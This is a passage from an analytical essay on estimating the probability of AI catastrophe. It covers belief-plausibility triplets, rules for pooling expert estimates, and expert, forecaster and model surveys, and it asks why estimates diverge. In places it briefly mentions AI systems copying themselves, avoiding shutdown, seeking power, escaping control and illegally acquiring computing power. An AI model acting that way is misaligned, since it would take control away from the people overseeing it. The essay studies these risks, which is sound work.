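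Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, terms from a theory by the mathematicians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Belief here counts only the evidence in favour of a claim, so it differs from a credence. Plausibility is one minus the evidence against the claim. The gap between them is ignorance, and when there is no gap, both equal the probability.

The theory suits second-hand evidence. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation supports his guilt to degree 0.8, but it doesn't support his innocence to degree 0.2, because we learn nothing in the 20% of cases where the witness is unreliable.

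Lohn would have experts on AI risk give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

Very different triplets can then produce the same probability. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] has no ignorance and gives catastrophe a 25% chance, much as a card player gives the next card a 25% chance of being a spade. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also comes out at 25%, but has almost no evidence either way. Plausibility is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. Two experts can also agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and still reach different probabilities. One with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] comes out at 0.1% and one with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] at 25%, because they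 disagree about how strong the case against it is and how much they don't know.

These are helpful distinctions, but the formula for the probability is a poor one when ignorance is high. It ignores the 99.6% that the expert doesn't know and takes the ratio of the tiny remainder. An expert who knows almost nothing about a particular risk should stay close to her base rate. If hers is 1%, and she fills in the unknown part with it, she gets

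0.001 + 0.996 × 0.01 = 1.1%

The two triplets then no longer agree, since [0.25, 0.75, 0] still gives 25%. Even the die's probability doesn't have to be 1/3, since someone who thinks each hidden side is as likely as not to have a star gets 5/12, or 42%. Any probability depends on an assumption about the hidden sides, and the formula includes one without stating it.

### What the triplet adds to a stated resilience

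A forecaster could describe the die without the triplet by saying that her probability is 33%, and that seeing one more side would move it to 50% if there was a star and to 25% if there wasn't. A decision-maker can then see how little evidence she has and how much turning the die over could change her estimate. Now suppose someone has glued the die inside a box with a window, so that nobody can ever examine the hidden sides. The triplet is the same as before, but waiting for more evidence is now pointless. In 2011, Obama needed to know whether waiting could bring more evidence, and a figure for ignorance wouldn't have shown him that.

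The triplet does show which way the evidence points. A minister who hears "2%, and it could easily move" doesn't know whether researchers have good reasons to expect safety or have merely found no reason for alarm. She could tell from [0.01, 0.6, 0.39] that they had a substantial case for safety, and from [0.01, 0.02, 0.97] that they didn't.

Plausibility is less useful for deciding what to worry about, because it can't rank one neglected danger above another. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may prompt governments to act more aggressively. But any claim that nobody has investigated is highly plausible in this technical sense, including the claim that a given precaution would itself cause a disaster.

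Lohn's simplest proposal, which needs none of the mathematics, is for policymakers to keep asking for the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event happening. The forecaster, who gives rogue AI by 2036 a 5.9% chance, could answer that the case for it rests on arguments about incentives and on laboratory tests that may not carry over to real use, while the case against it rests mostly on a base rate of 1%, which someone else might set at 12%. She could add that her estimate would rise to about 50% if she learned that current alignment methods would fail unnoticed on superintelligent systems, and fall to about 1% if she learned that they wouldn't.

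### Combining experts who disagree

The theory's mathematics is meant to help when experts disagree. Lohn takes two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and combines their estimates in several ways. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen. The analyst might also consider each expert only 30% reliable, multiply the certainties by 0.3, and count everything else as ignorance.

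She then needs a rule for conflict. If the experts have no ignorance, the chance that one is right about catastrophe while the other is right about safety is

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

They can't both be right, so we have to reassign or discard this 0.29. Yager's rule adds it to ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest. Logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging, is meant for experts who have seen the same evidence but disagree.

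| Treatment of the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of safety, 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of safety, 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Certainty of safety, 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

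The same two experts can thus support a Belief of 3% or 32%. Lohn admits that this is an important shortcoming, that some of the rules can give paradoxical results, and that none is always best. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that he has concussion. Each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards every combination in which the diagnoses conflict, so it gives a tumour a Belief of 100%.

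The 4.2% in the table looks just as odd, since it is far below both experts' estimates. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same result as Bayes' rule with two independent pieces of evidence and a prior of 50%. Relative to that prior, 15% and 20% both count as evidence against catastrophe, so combining them gives a lower estimate than either one alone.

But hardly anyone starts from 50% for rogue AI. Suppose both experts started at 1%. Each has then found strong evidence for catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio of about 17.5 for the expert who reached 15% and 24.75 for the one who reached 20%. If their evidence is independent, we should multiply the prior odds of 1 to 99 by both ratios, which gives odds of about 4.4 to 1, or a credence of 81%. The same two estimates would combine to 4% if both experts had started at 50%, so the combined estimate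 depends on where they started.

The 81% is no more believable than the 4%, because real experts on AI risk don't have independent evidence. They read the same papers, and they probably all know about the Hugging Face break-in. If they share all their evidence, there are no new likelihood ratios to multiply, and logarithmic pooling of their plain probabilities gives about 17%. Most pairs of experts share only some of their evidence, so an analyst has to ask them what they have both read and what they believed before they read it.

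## What experts and forecasters say, and why they differ

Researchers usually ask experts for a probability and seldom ask how they reached it. The typical answer has ranged from about 0.1% in one group to about 50% in another. Some of this spread is real disagreement, and some arises because the groups answered different questions.

### The death of a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel began with 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each early survey (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of all people die within five years.

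The experts also answered under two hypothetical scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

This event, like the one in Hubinger's post, only partly overlaps with rogue AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes how the Institute put a similar question to four leading AI models in September 2026. Each model searches the web and submits its own probabilities, and the Institute publishes the median. The Institute repeats the exercise weekly, according to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

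The Institute had already asked about this kind of catastrophe in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The table gives each group's median answer.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
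| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI experts of 2022 gave 12% by 2100, and the panel experts of 2026 gave 5%. The Institute recruited the two groups separately, so the drop may only reflect who took part, rather than experts becoming less worried.

The tournament's participants also estimated the probability of human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Individual estimates differed much more than these medians. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

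The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Claude Opus 5 gave the lowest, and the median of 6% implies that the other three each gave at least 4.5%. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this skill carries over to other kinds. The models' forecasts also aren't independent of the human ones, because a model that searches the web can read the panel's published figures.

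### Whether the language models' 10% is evidence

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The wording came from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question.

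The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. When the models were given four possible causes, 88% of their answers were rogue AI.

Treating this as 241 separate opinions in favour of 10% would be a mistake, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included the 2023 survey and its results. They referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. A model that repeats what people have written will output roughly 10% whether the real risk is 1% or 50%. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the answer should hardly change anyone's credence. Kauk also thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

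Two results are harder to explain as models simply repeating what people have written. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate was 7.0% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer also raised the upper end of their stated range, although their best guess barely changed. The more capable models may take into account something about AI that the others miss, or they may just have learned more of what worried researchers have written.

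Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training and then asking it to estimate the risk. An estimate of 10% from that model would be more interesting. For now, the study is weak evidence of how large the risk is, though it is good evidence of the estimates people get from AI models.

### Arguing for months without agreeing

The 2022 tournament paid participants for persuading one another, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating by Bayes' rule. They find it less puzzling if people seek evidence for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will soon embarrass them.

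Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These believers also overestimated how high other people's long-term forecasts would be. Both findings fit the explanation, but a person could also make ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones because she expects the danger to arrive late. The evidence also covers only believers, and sceptics can look for confirmation too.

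Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane reasons. One said they had waited more than a week for feedback and forgotten the subject in the meantime, and that their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls because written comments seemed a poor way to discuss such complicated questions.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, this time with 22 people and eight weeks of discussion that included video calls. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

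During the project, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments hadn't caused their changes. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. With only 22 participants, this isn't conclusive, but it is some evidence against the idea that the two sides disagree because they haven't listened to each other.

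### Different events and dates

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher figures for the near future. Between September and November 2025, they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts rated only the risks they knew about. Those who rated AI misalignment gave, on average, about a 17% probability of a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions, and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

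The Delphi study's 17% is more than fifty times the panel experts' 0.3% for 2030, but the study used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. It counted a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or similarly large harm to something like democracy, while the panel's question required about 800 million deaths. The Delphi figures are also means, which can be much higher than medians. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the mean was more than three times the median.

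Nobody asked the Delphi experts the panel's question, so we can't tell how much the two groups would still have differed. But the panel's own forecasts varied greatly with the size of the event. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, but only 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity. The people and the deadline were the same, so the whole difference comes from the description of the event.

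Two people can also expect the same future but give different probabilities because they read the same description differently. The panel experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause, and if AI progress was rapid, the median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk this century to AI. Forecasters who attributed a larger share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If terrorists used AI to help design a virus, the first group would probably count the deaths as AI-caused, while some of the second might not.

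The two groups in the 2023 project disagreed partly about timing. The Institute also asked them how likely a wider set of bad outcomes was over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years.

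This result is striking because the groups' estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150. However, the question changed both the deadline and the list of outcomes, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A sceptic who expects AI to make people miserable in 2700 and someone who expects it to kill them in 2050 still disagree, even if both answer 35%.

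### Different expectations about AI progress

Among the panel experts, rapid progress raised the median estimate for 2050 from 1% to 5%, and the estimate for 2100 from 2% to 10%. The estimate for 2030 rose by a larger factor, about twelve. Forecasters on both sides argued that faster progress leaves less time for governments and the public to adapt. The four AI models' estimates for 2030 also rose, by a factor of 1.42, under the assumption that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be towards the high end of each model's forecast.

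The panel's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Two people who accept both figures would therefore differ only fivefold, even if one were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. Some experts may connect progress and danger more strongly than the median expert does.

The 2023 project supports the view that near-term progress explains only part of the gap. Participants looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, though, the answer to one of the top questions would reduce a 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points, or 5%.

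The 5% comes from participants' predictions of how they would change their minds, and they may react differently when the answers arrive. Several questions together could also close more of the gap than one, but the questions overlap, and the Institute didn't know by how much. An AI that seeks power, for example, is probably also more likely to copy itself.

Both groups expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

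Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, similarly found that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast differed about existential risk mostly because of their forecasts and claims about causes, and rarely because of current facts. The researchers used language models to extract the guests' arguments from interviews and sort each premise into a type, such as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions.

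The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on what today's systems can do. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. A better survey of current AI systems would therefore do little to settle their disagreement unless it also provided evidence on those two questions.

The podcast study can show which arguments people use in public, but not why they hold their views. Guests may leave out their real reasons, and three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to infer. Value premises were the type most often left unstated, so the method may be least reliable on the claim that values matter little. The 2023 project makes that claim more believable, because its participants spent weeks questioning one another and also disagreed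 mainly about what would happen.

### Different general outlooks

In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher probabilities for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Knowledge of AI wouldn't explain that. Some people may expect the world to be more dangerous, or they may use small probabilities differently, so that one person writes 1% for something she considers very unlikely and another writes 0.001%. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

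In the 2023 groups, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction improbable. The concerned participants thought that people would be in serious trouble once a more intelligent competitor existed, because humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

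A reader of the project's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on AI, in which case they may be protecting a belief they are attached to. Another reader replied that people who predict a break with history have to rely on arguments because they can't point to the record, as sceptics can. A third answered that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

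The 2023 project shows that people with different outlooks give different estimates, but not that the outlooks cause the estimates. Someone could also come to distrust theoretical arguments because she had already rejected the one about rogue AI. Researchers could investigate this by giving both groups long arguments about subjects in which they have no stake, which the project didn't do.

### Who chooses to take part

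About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That community has long taken AI risk seriously, so the experts' higher estimates may partly reflect whom the Institute recruited. Experts also dropped out far more often than superforecasters (51% compared with 19%). One commenter suggested that the experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project were probably also more open to unusual ideas, but nobody measured this.

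For the 2023 project, the Institute deliberately selected two groups that disagreed strongly, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't indicate how common either view is. The project can still show what the two kinds of people disagree about.

Some surveys sample people who already care about the risk. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. A commenter pointed out that people who expect advanced AI to be far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that people who worry mainly about present harms are unlikely to attend a meeting with that name.

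Voluntary surveys can have the same problem in a milder form. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues could track two of their four recruitment channels. They invited 826 people through those two channels, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. They acknowledge that worried experts may have been more likely to reply.

An invented case gives an idea of the possible size of this effect. Suppose there are 1,000 experts, of whom 200 give AI catastrophe a 20% chance and 800 give it 1%. Their average is 4.8%. If 40% of the worried experts and 15% of the others reply, the researchers receive 80 worried answers and 120 calm ones, a response rate of 20%. The average answer is then

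(80 × 20% + 120 × 1%) / 200 = 8.6%

The worried experts were almost three times as likely to reply, but the average less than doubled. This kind of selection would have to be far more extreme to raise an average from 0.3% to 17%, though it can still distort a survey badly.

Specialists in AI risk may give high estimates because people who were already worried chose to study it, or because studying it made them worried. Only in the second case would their concern suggest that outsiders have missed something. Researchers can't separate the two explanations with a single survey, but they could question students before and after they learn about the subject, and compare them with students who study something else.

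### How the question is put

The clearest evidence that format matters comes from the public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as odds and saw examples of very unlikely events, the median was roughly a million times lower. Both the format and the examples differed, so it isn't clear which had more influence. People who see a percentage scale may think of numbers from 1 to 99, while seeing "1 in 10 million" reminds them that chances can be that small.

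An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's own participants, because many of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Nobody had tested the effect on these participants, and another commenter replied that even a much smaller one could change their estimates a thousandfold.

Surveys that produce different estimates usually differ in several ways at once. An audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered with 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several possible reasons. The audience was a different population from the researchers and had chosen to attend. The organisers had added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI development to the question and had people choose from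 ranges instead of filling in a blank. AI had also advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The comparison can't show how much any one of these differences mattered.

Readers can also mistake a share of respondents for a probability. In a survey of national security practitioners, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* found that 33% expected AI to escape human control within ten years with no way to regain it. That doesn't mean the group gave that outcome a 33% chance. In the same survey, 40% saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed 10 million people, so the median answer to that question was below 5%.

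The Forecasting Research Institute made a related mistake with an early panel survey. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress in 2030, but reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert is sure that progress will be a borderline case, which 40% of the panel will call rapid. She should answer 40%, even though she is certain that most of the panel won't. The ninth wave's figures for slow and rapid progress don't have this problem, because panelists estimated what would happen in each future, not how likely that future is.

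## Working out which other estimates would be reasonable

Scribner reports that Roman Yampolskiy has put his p(doom) at 99.99%, while *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) gives Yann LeCun's probability of extinction as below 0.01%. A forecaster who has reached her own figure still has to decide which others are reasonable. The range of reasonable credences contains every credence that an informed person could defend on the same evidence without an error of fact or logic. A survey doesn't measure this range, because it also includes estimates that people gave but couldn't defend.

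### What people confuse the range with

The range of reasonable estimates differs from the spread of estimates people gave. The spread can be too wide because some people make mistakes. Ed sincerely estimated a 5% chance of a Yellowstone eruption, but nobody who had read the geologists' evidence could defend that number. The spread can also be too narrow. If everyone in a survey has read the same few books, their answers may cluster around 10% even though 1% would be just as reasonable given the evidence.

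A forecaster's error bar describes how far she expects her own estimate to move, so it also differs from the range of reasonable estimates. With the trick coin, the error bar is wide but only one estimate is reasonable. The opposite can happen when someone starts with a very strong opinion. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that such an analyst may see no room for doubt even if she can't justify her view with facts about the case. In 2002, US intelligence agencies took Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes as a sign that it meant to build uranium centrifuges, but analysts at the State Department disagreed. A colleague who felt no doubt about the tubes would have been wrong to conclude that no sensible person could have any.

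The range of reasonable estimates also differs from an imprecise credence, which belongs to one person. Someone's credence might be the whole interval from 1% to 20%, and they might think that everyone with the same evidence should have that same interval.

### How data bring different starting points together

The range of reasonable estimates for rogue AI is wide mainly because people can start from different priors and have little data to correct them. Suppose one person starts with Beta(1, 1), as Laplace did, and another with Beta(1, 99). They then watch the same trials, and the event never happens.

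| Trials without an occurrence | Starting from Beta(1, 1) | Starting from Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.09% |

The first prior carries as much weight as two imaginary trials, and the second as much as a hundred. Ten real trials easily outweigh two imaginary ones but not a hundred, so the two people's estimates still differ by a factor of nine. After a thousand trials, the estimates differ by only a tenth, and it hardly matters whose prior was right. Rogue AI belongs near the top of the table, because years in which no system could have caused a catastrophe barely count as trials.

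David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. If two people share an ever-growing stream of evidence that eventually settles every question, each should be certain that their opinions will merge. The main condition is that neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Nielsen and Stewart object in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that this condition assumes a lot of agreement from the outset, which rationality doesn't require. The theorem also describes what happens with unlimited evidence, so it doesn't show how close two people's opinions should be by 2036.

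Some disagreements would remain however much more data of the same kind we collected. Suppose a clinic hears back from 80% of its patients, and half of those have recovered. The recovery rate among all its patients could be anything from 40%, if none of those who didn't reply recovered, to 60%, if all of them did. Treating a million more patients wouldn't narrow this range if a fifth of them also failed to reply. Economists call such a quantity partially identified. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that this problem is often more serious than having too small a sample.

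The clinic could get a single figure by assuming that the patients it hasn't heard from recovered as often as the others. Manski thinks weak assumptions usually produce a range that many people can accept, while strong ones produce an exact answer that people will dispute. He calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes", and the term fits many arguments about p(doom).

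### Whether evidence can separate the rival outlooks

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* applies this idea to AI. Its author calls a probability canonical if it stays much the same across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence, and argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical. The chance of a giant asteroid hitting Earth is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it and would lead any reasonable person towards a similar figure.

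The essay uses Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to illustrate two contrasting outlooks, though its author doesn't claim to speak for them. Bostrom, a philosopher, has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will eventually die if nothing changes. Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, replied with a parable that treats AGI as an approaching asteroid. Bostrom's paper considers risks from 1% to 99%, so it doesn't depend on one figure.

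According to the essay, both outlooks fit the history of AI to date equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore about 1, and people on each side keep the credence they started with.

Even an ideal reasoner may have no single right place to start. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of such a reasoner, gives more weight to simpler theories. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses a theory, and each extra bit halves the theory's weight. That length depends on the programming language used, so the weight does too. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that earlier research describes the method as highly dependent on the choice of language.

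To see how much the choice can matter, suppose that pessimistic theories give a catastrophe a 50% chance and optimistic ones give it 1%. In a language that makes the pessimistic theories two bits shorter, they get four times the weight of the others:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 1% = 40%

In a language that makes them two bits longer, the weights swap:

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 11%

A difference of ten bits in each direction would give answers of almost 50% and about 1%. The author accepts that the gap can't exceed the number of bits needed to translate one language into the other. The conclusion is therefore that the evidence leaves a range of answers open, though not all numbers are equally good.

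A reader objected that unprecedented events can be predictable. If aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor saw one the size of the Moon approaching, they could work out from physics what would happen. Similarly, people who argue about AI appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and politics, and others can check those facts. The reader thought an ideal reasoner could settle the question with information we already have.

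The author agreed about the aliens because the mechanism would be known even though the event was new. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. More facts don't help if both sides expected them, and the two sides can agree about the present and still predict different outcomes. Even a perfect simulation of the future wouldn't settle everything, since somebody would still have to decide whether the result counted as doom.

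The reader is right that everyday facts bear on the question. Two outlooks rarely predict the same history with exactly the same confidence, and the author concedes that one is more accurate than the other on some points. Suppose that, five years ago, pessimists would have given something like the Hugging Face break-in a 60% chance by now, and optimists 30%. The likelihood ratio is 2, which is weak evidence. But ten separate findings of that strength, all favoring the same side, would multiply to a ratio of about 1,000. The author's answer does help explain why agreement has been so slow, since people can adjust their stories after each finding.

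The essay also goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't wash out the priors. That would be true of a thousand years with harmless systems. But consider a pessimist who thinks that superintelligent systems, once built, would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. On her view, the chance of a thousand quiet years is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. Such a record would be overwhelming evidence against her view. Only someone who expected the systems to behave well for a thousand years before turning on us could ignore it.

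### When the same news moves people in opposite directions

The essay's stronger point is that a finding can move people's estimates further apart. Suppose a new AI model discovers a large number of unknown security flaws in software. A pessimist concludes that AI abilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, so she raises her estimate of the risk. An optimist expects the discovery to frighten governments into regulating AI in time, so he lowers his.

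People have disagreed about whether real incidents are reassuring or alarming. *My p(doom) is 17.42%* treats the recent cases of AI systems escaping control as partly good news, because AI companies and governments took notice. Someone who sees the same cases as proof that safeguards don't work would raise her estimate.

Nielsen and Stewart show that two people can both follow Bayes' rule and still disagree more strongly after seeing the same evidence, so growing disagreement doesn't have to mean that one side is reasoning badly. Psychologists found this pattern in 1979 among people who read the same mixed evidence about the death penalty, and some thought that no sensible rule for learning could permit it. In Nielsen and Stewart's example, two polling experts consider an election in which each of two parties must choose between two candidates.

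| Chance of winning the election | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Party A, candidate 1 | 17% | 50% |
| Party A, candidate 2 | 25% | 8% |
| Party B, candidate 3 | 33% | 25% |
| Party B, candidate 4 | 25% | 17% |
| Party A before the primaries | 42% | 58% |
| Party A after candidates 1 and 3 are nominated | 33% | 67% |

The first expert thinks Party A has picked its weaker candidate, and the second thinks it has picked its stronger one. The same news moves their estimates further apart, though neither has made a mistake. This happens exactly when the news has a likelihood ratio below 1 for the person who started lower and above 1 for the person who started higher.

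The experts will soon be able to check their estimates against an election result, whereas people who disagree about rogue AI may wait decades. The essay's author therefore suggests that rivals agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. One suggested event is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power. Agreeing in advance is sensible, but it may not narrow the disagreement quickly, since the sceptics and concerned experts in the 2023 project expected the answer to even one of their best questions to close little of the gap between them.

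The author also objects to defining doom as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because people might always recover later and so no finite observation can confirm it. Any practical test has to stop at some point and will misclassify some futures, and two people may choose different tests. This is a good reason to avoid the definition, but it doesn't apply to a forecast that more than a tenth of humanity will die by a given date, which people could check.

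### Whether the same evidence can support two answers

Suppose two forecasters have read the same material, and one still gives rogue AI a probability of 1% while the other gives it 20%. Philosophers disagree about whether at least one of them must be irrational. According to a view called uniqueness, a body of evidence supports only one attitude towards any claim. Permissivism is the view that it sometimes allows several.

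In defence of permissivism, Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, quotes the philosopher Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Some of them may be irrational, but it seems unlikely that everyone on the losing side is. Schoenfield argues that the palaeontologists can share the same relevant evidence despite having led different lives, because they get it from books and papers they can all read. If every small difference in experience counted as a difference in relevant evidence, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist knows more about dinosaurs than a philosopher does, since the philosopher might have had experiences the palaeontologist hasn't, such as visiting more grocery stores in Ohio.

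Schoenfield also asks what could make one exact number correct. Everyone should be very confident that there are more than three hundred elephants, but no known principle of reasoning determines exactly how confident. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to find such principles and failed. A defender of uniqueness can say that the correct number exists even if nobody can derive it, though this leaves a great many facts about rationality unexplained. She could also say that the evidence supports one imprecise credence instead of one number.

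The philosopher Roger White's main objection to permissivism is that it makes belief arbitrary. He imagines a person who thinks her evidence permits her either to believe a claim or to reject it. She can study the evidence, or she can pick one of two pills at random, one of which will make her believe the claim and the other reject it. If both beliefs are equally rational, it is hard to see why she should study the evidence. A forecaster who estimates 4% but considers 20% equally reasonable seems to be in the same position, and might as well choose between them at random.

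Schoenfield replies that people have different standards for weighing evidence. For someone who uses Bayes' rule, these standards are her priors, including her views about how likely each piece of evidence would be if a claim were true. Having standards involves thinking that they tend to lead to the truth. The forecaster therefore expects to do better by applying hers than by picking a number at random, and she would refuse a pill that changed them. She can admit that other standards are just as rational without thinking they are as likely to lead to the truth.

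White could ask why the forecaster trusts her own standards. Schoenfield grants that she has no independent reason to, but says that a defender of uniqueness can't give an independent reason for trusting her own standards either. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that this appeal to standards fails to solve the problem. It seems to help only the forecaster herself. A minister with no settled way of weighing arguments about AI, who hears 4% from one expert and 20% from another, learns nothing from being told that each expert trusts her own standards.

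Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a different difficulty about the edge of the range. If you think that everything from 1% to 20% is permitted, but you aren't sure exactly where the limits are, then holding 20% risks being irrational in a way that holding 10% doesn't. It is then hard to see how 20% could be as rational for you as 10%. A permissivist could answer that people should follow their standards wherever these lead. But a forecaster whose own figure is at the end of the range she calls reasonable should check whether she has drawn the range too narrowly on that side.

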